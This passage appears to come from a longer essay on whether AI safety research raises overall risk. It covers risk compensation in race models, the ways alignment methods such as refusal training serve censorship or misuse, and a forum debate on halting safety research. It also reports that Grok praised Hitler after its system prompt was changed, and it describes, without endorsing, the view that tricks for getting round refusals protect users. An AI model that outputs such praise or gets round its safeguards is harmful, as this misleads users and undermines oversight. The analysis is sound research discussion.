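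Trager and other co-authors also built the model behind the web app. In this model, developers choose from a range of performance levels, and competition can cancel out a safety gain entirely. According to Modeling Cooperation, total risk ends up higher than before only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Small improvements are most likely to be offset when developers are fairly careful, because they have room to take more risk. Reckless developers have already pushed performance as far as they can, so any safety gain reduces the risk.

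Other models partly support this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms that share a risk of disaster race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high. If that is right, lowering the risk could start a race the firms would otherwise have avoided. But these models are simple, and *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a post about a related model, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

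There is little evidence about real behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants took their opponent's previous choice into account and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This supports the assumption that competition makes people accept more risk. To detect risk compensation, researchers would have to make the unsafe option safer and see whether people chose it more often. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI company responded to a safety result in this way. This would be hard to show because companies have many other reasons to move faster.

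### Obedient models in the wrong hands

An aligned AI, in the narrow technical sense, tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a would-be dictator needs such an AI too. They consider an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity, which may take over if it is misaligned, or may be used by a small group to take over if it obeys them. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions, so deliberate misuse on that scale requires at least some alignment.

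The trade-off is not logically necessary, because a system aligned with everyone's interests would leave nobody out. In practice, though, people who can retrain a model can use alignment techniques to replace its goals. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their constitutional method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". How easily outsiders can exploit a technique depends on their access to the model. RLHF requires permission to fine-tune it. Representation engineering changes behaviour by inserting concepts such as honesty into the model's internal activity, and it can also make a model more dishonest. It requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has, unless the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it.

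Some safety goals conflict. Researchers have long wanted AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it from outside, but someone who stole a corrigible model could also change its behaviour. A model with stable goals would be harder to misuse but also harder to fix. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see robustness as a good candidate for reducing this trade-off, since it makes behaviour steadier without giving anybody a new way to steer the model. They also consider AI control promising.

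Less dramatic misuse is already happening. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk had his company's chatbot Grok adjusted to fit his political views, apparently through changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

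These cases show that governments and companies use alignment methods for political control, but not how much safety researchers contributed. Keyword filters are older than language models, and anyone who runs a chatbot can edit its instructions. A government can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Safety research is most closely linked to political control through refusal training, which works in much the same way whether the forbidden subject is bomb-making or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Better refusal training doesn't have to add any general capability, so it can pass the strict version of the test.

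Neither pair of researchers wants alignment research to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that even techniques that inevitably increase misuse may be worth using, depending on how much they change the risks of misuse and misalignment. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of people driven to suicide after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and expect the harm from misalignment to grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

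### The call to stop safety research

In one forum discussion, some people argued that safety research should stop because it still solves only easy problems, gives AI companies free help and speeds up capabilities. By fixing the failures that people can understand, researchers may also leave only failures that nobody can anticipate. Some supporters of stopping added that alignment has a limit, because nobody could fully control the effects of a system that runs without human help.

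One participant objected that the proposal applied mainly to work on current models, such as interpretability and testing, and not to more theoretical approaches. Another argued that engineers usually reach hard problems through easier ones, and that nobody could have landed rockets on barges without first learning from simpler control systems. A supporter of the research replied that it must advance working alignment faster than it advances dangerous AI, and complained that hardly anyone has a specific account of how work on language models leads to a safe AGI. That complaint is fair, but it is a reason to plan the research better.

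The practical objection to halting safety research is harder to answer. Capabilities research would continue, and companies with unreliable models might try to get more value from them by making them more capable. One participant added that so few people work on safety that stopping their research would barely slow capabilities but would end nearly all progress on safety. This reasoning doesn't address misuse or early release, where the harm doesn't depend on how many people work on capabilities. But it suggests that a general halt would be a poor way to slow AI down.

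A libertarian argument also supports the call to stop. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing, the view that adults should decide for themselves what information to request, just as Microsoft does not check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, tricks for getting round a model's refusals protect users from censorship, and researchers should leave them alone. This argument applies to certain safeguards but has little force against research on systems that act against the wishes of all their users.

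### What a fuller test would measure

The x-risk sheet already includes a question about how a project could hasten existential risks, so a conscientious researcher could mention any of these effects. A fuller test would include direct questions about them. Would the result lead someone to release a system they would otherwise hold back? How much of the safety gain would developers give up for better performance? Who could use the method, and against whom?

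Suppose a system has a 60% chance of release and a 10% risk of catastrophe if released, for a total risk of 6%. A new method halves the risk from release to 5%, but developers respond by pushing performance further, which raises it to 7%. The method also adds 1 percentage point of risk from misuse and raises the chance of release to 80%. The total is now 80% × 8% = 6.4%, slightly higher than before. If the chance of release had stayed at 60%, the total would have fallen to 4.8%.

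No benchmark provides these numbers, so researchers would have to guess them for their own projects. More modestly, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method makes misuse easier. They also want safety evaluations to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

Similar requirements have had discouraging results. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the impact statements that a leading machine learning conference required in 2020. It found that most authors engaged with the question superficially and emphasised the benefits of their work. The conference that published Ball and Hackemann's paper lets many authors meet its impact statement requirement with a standard sentence.
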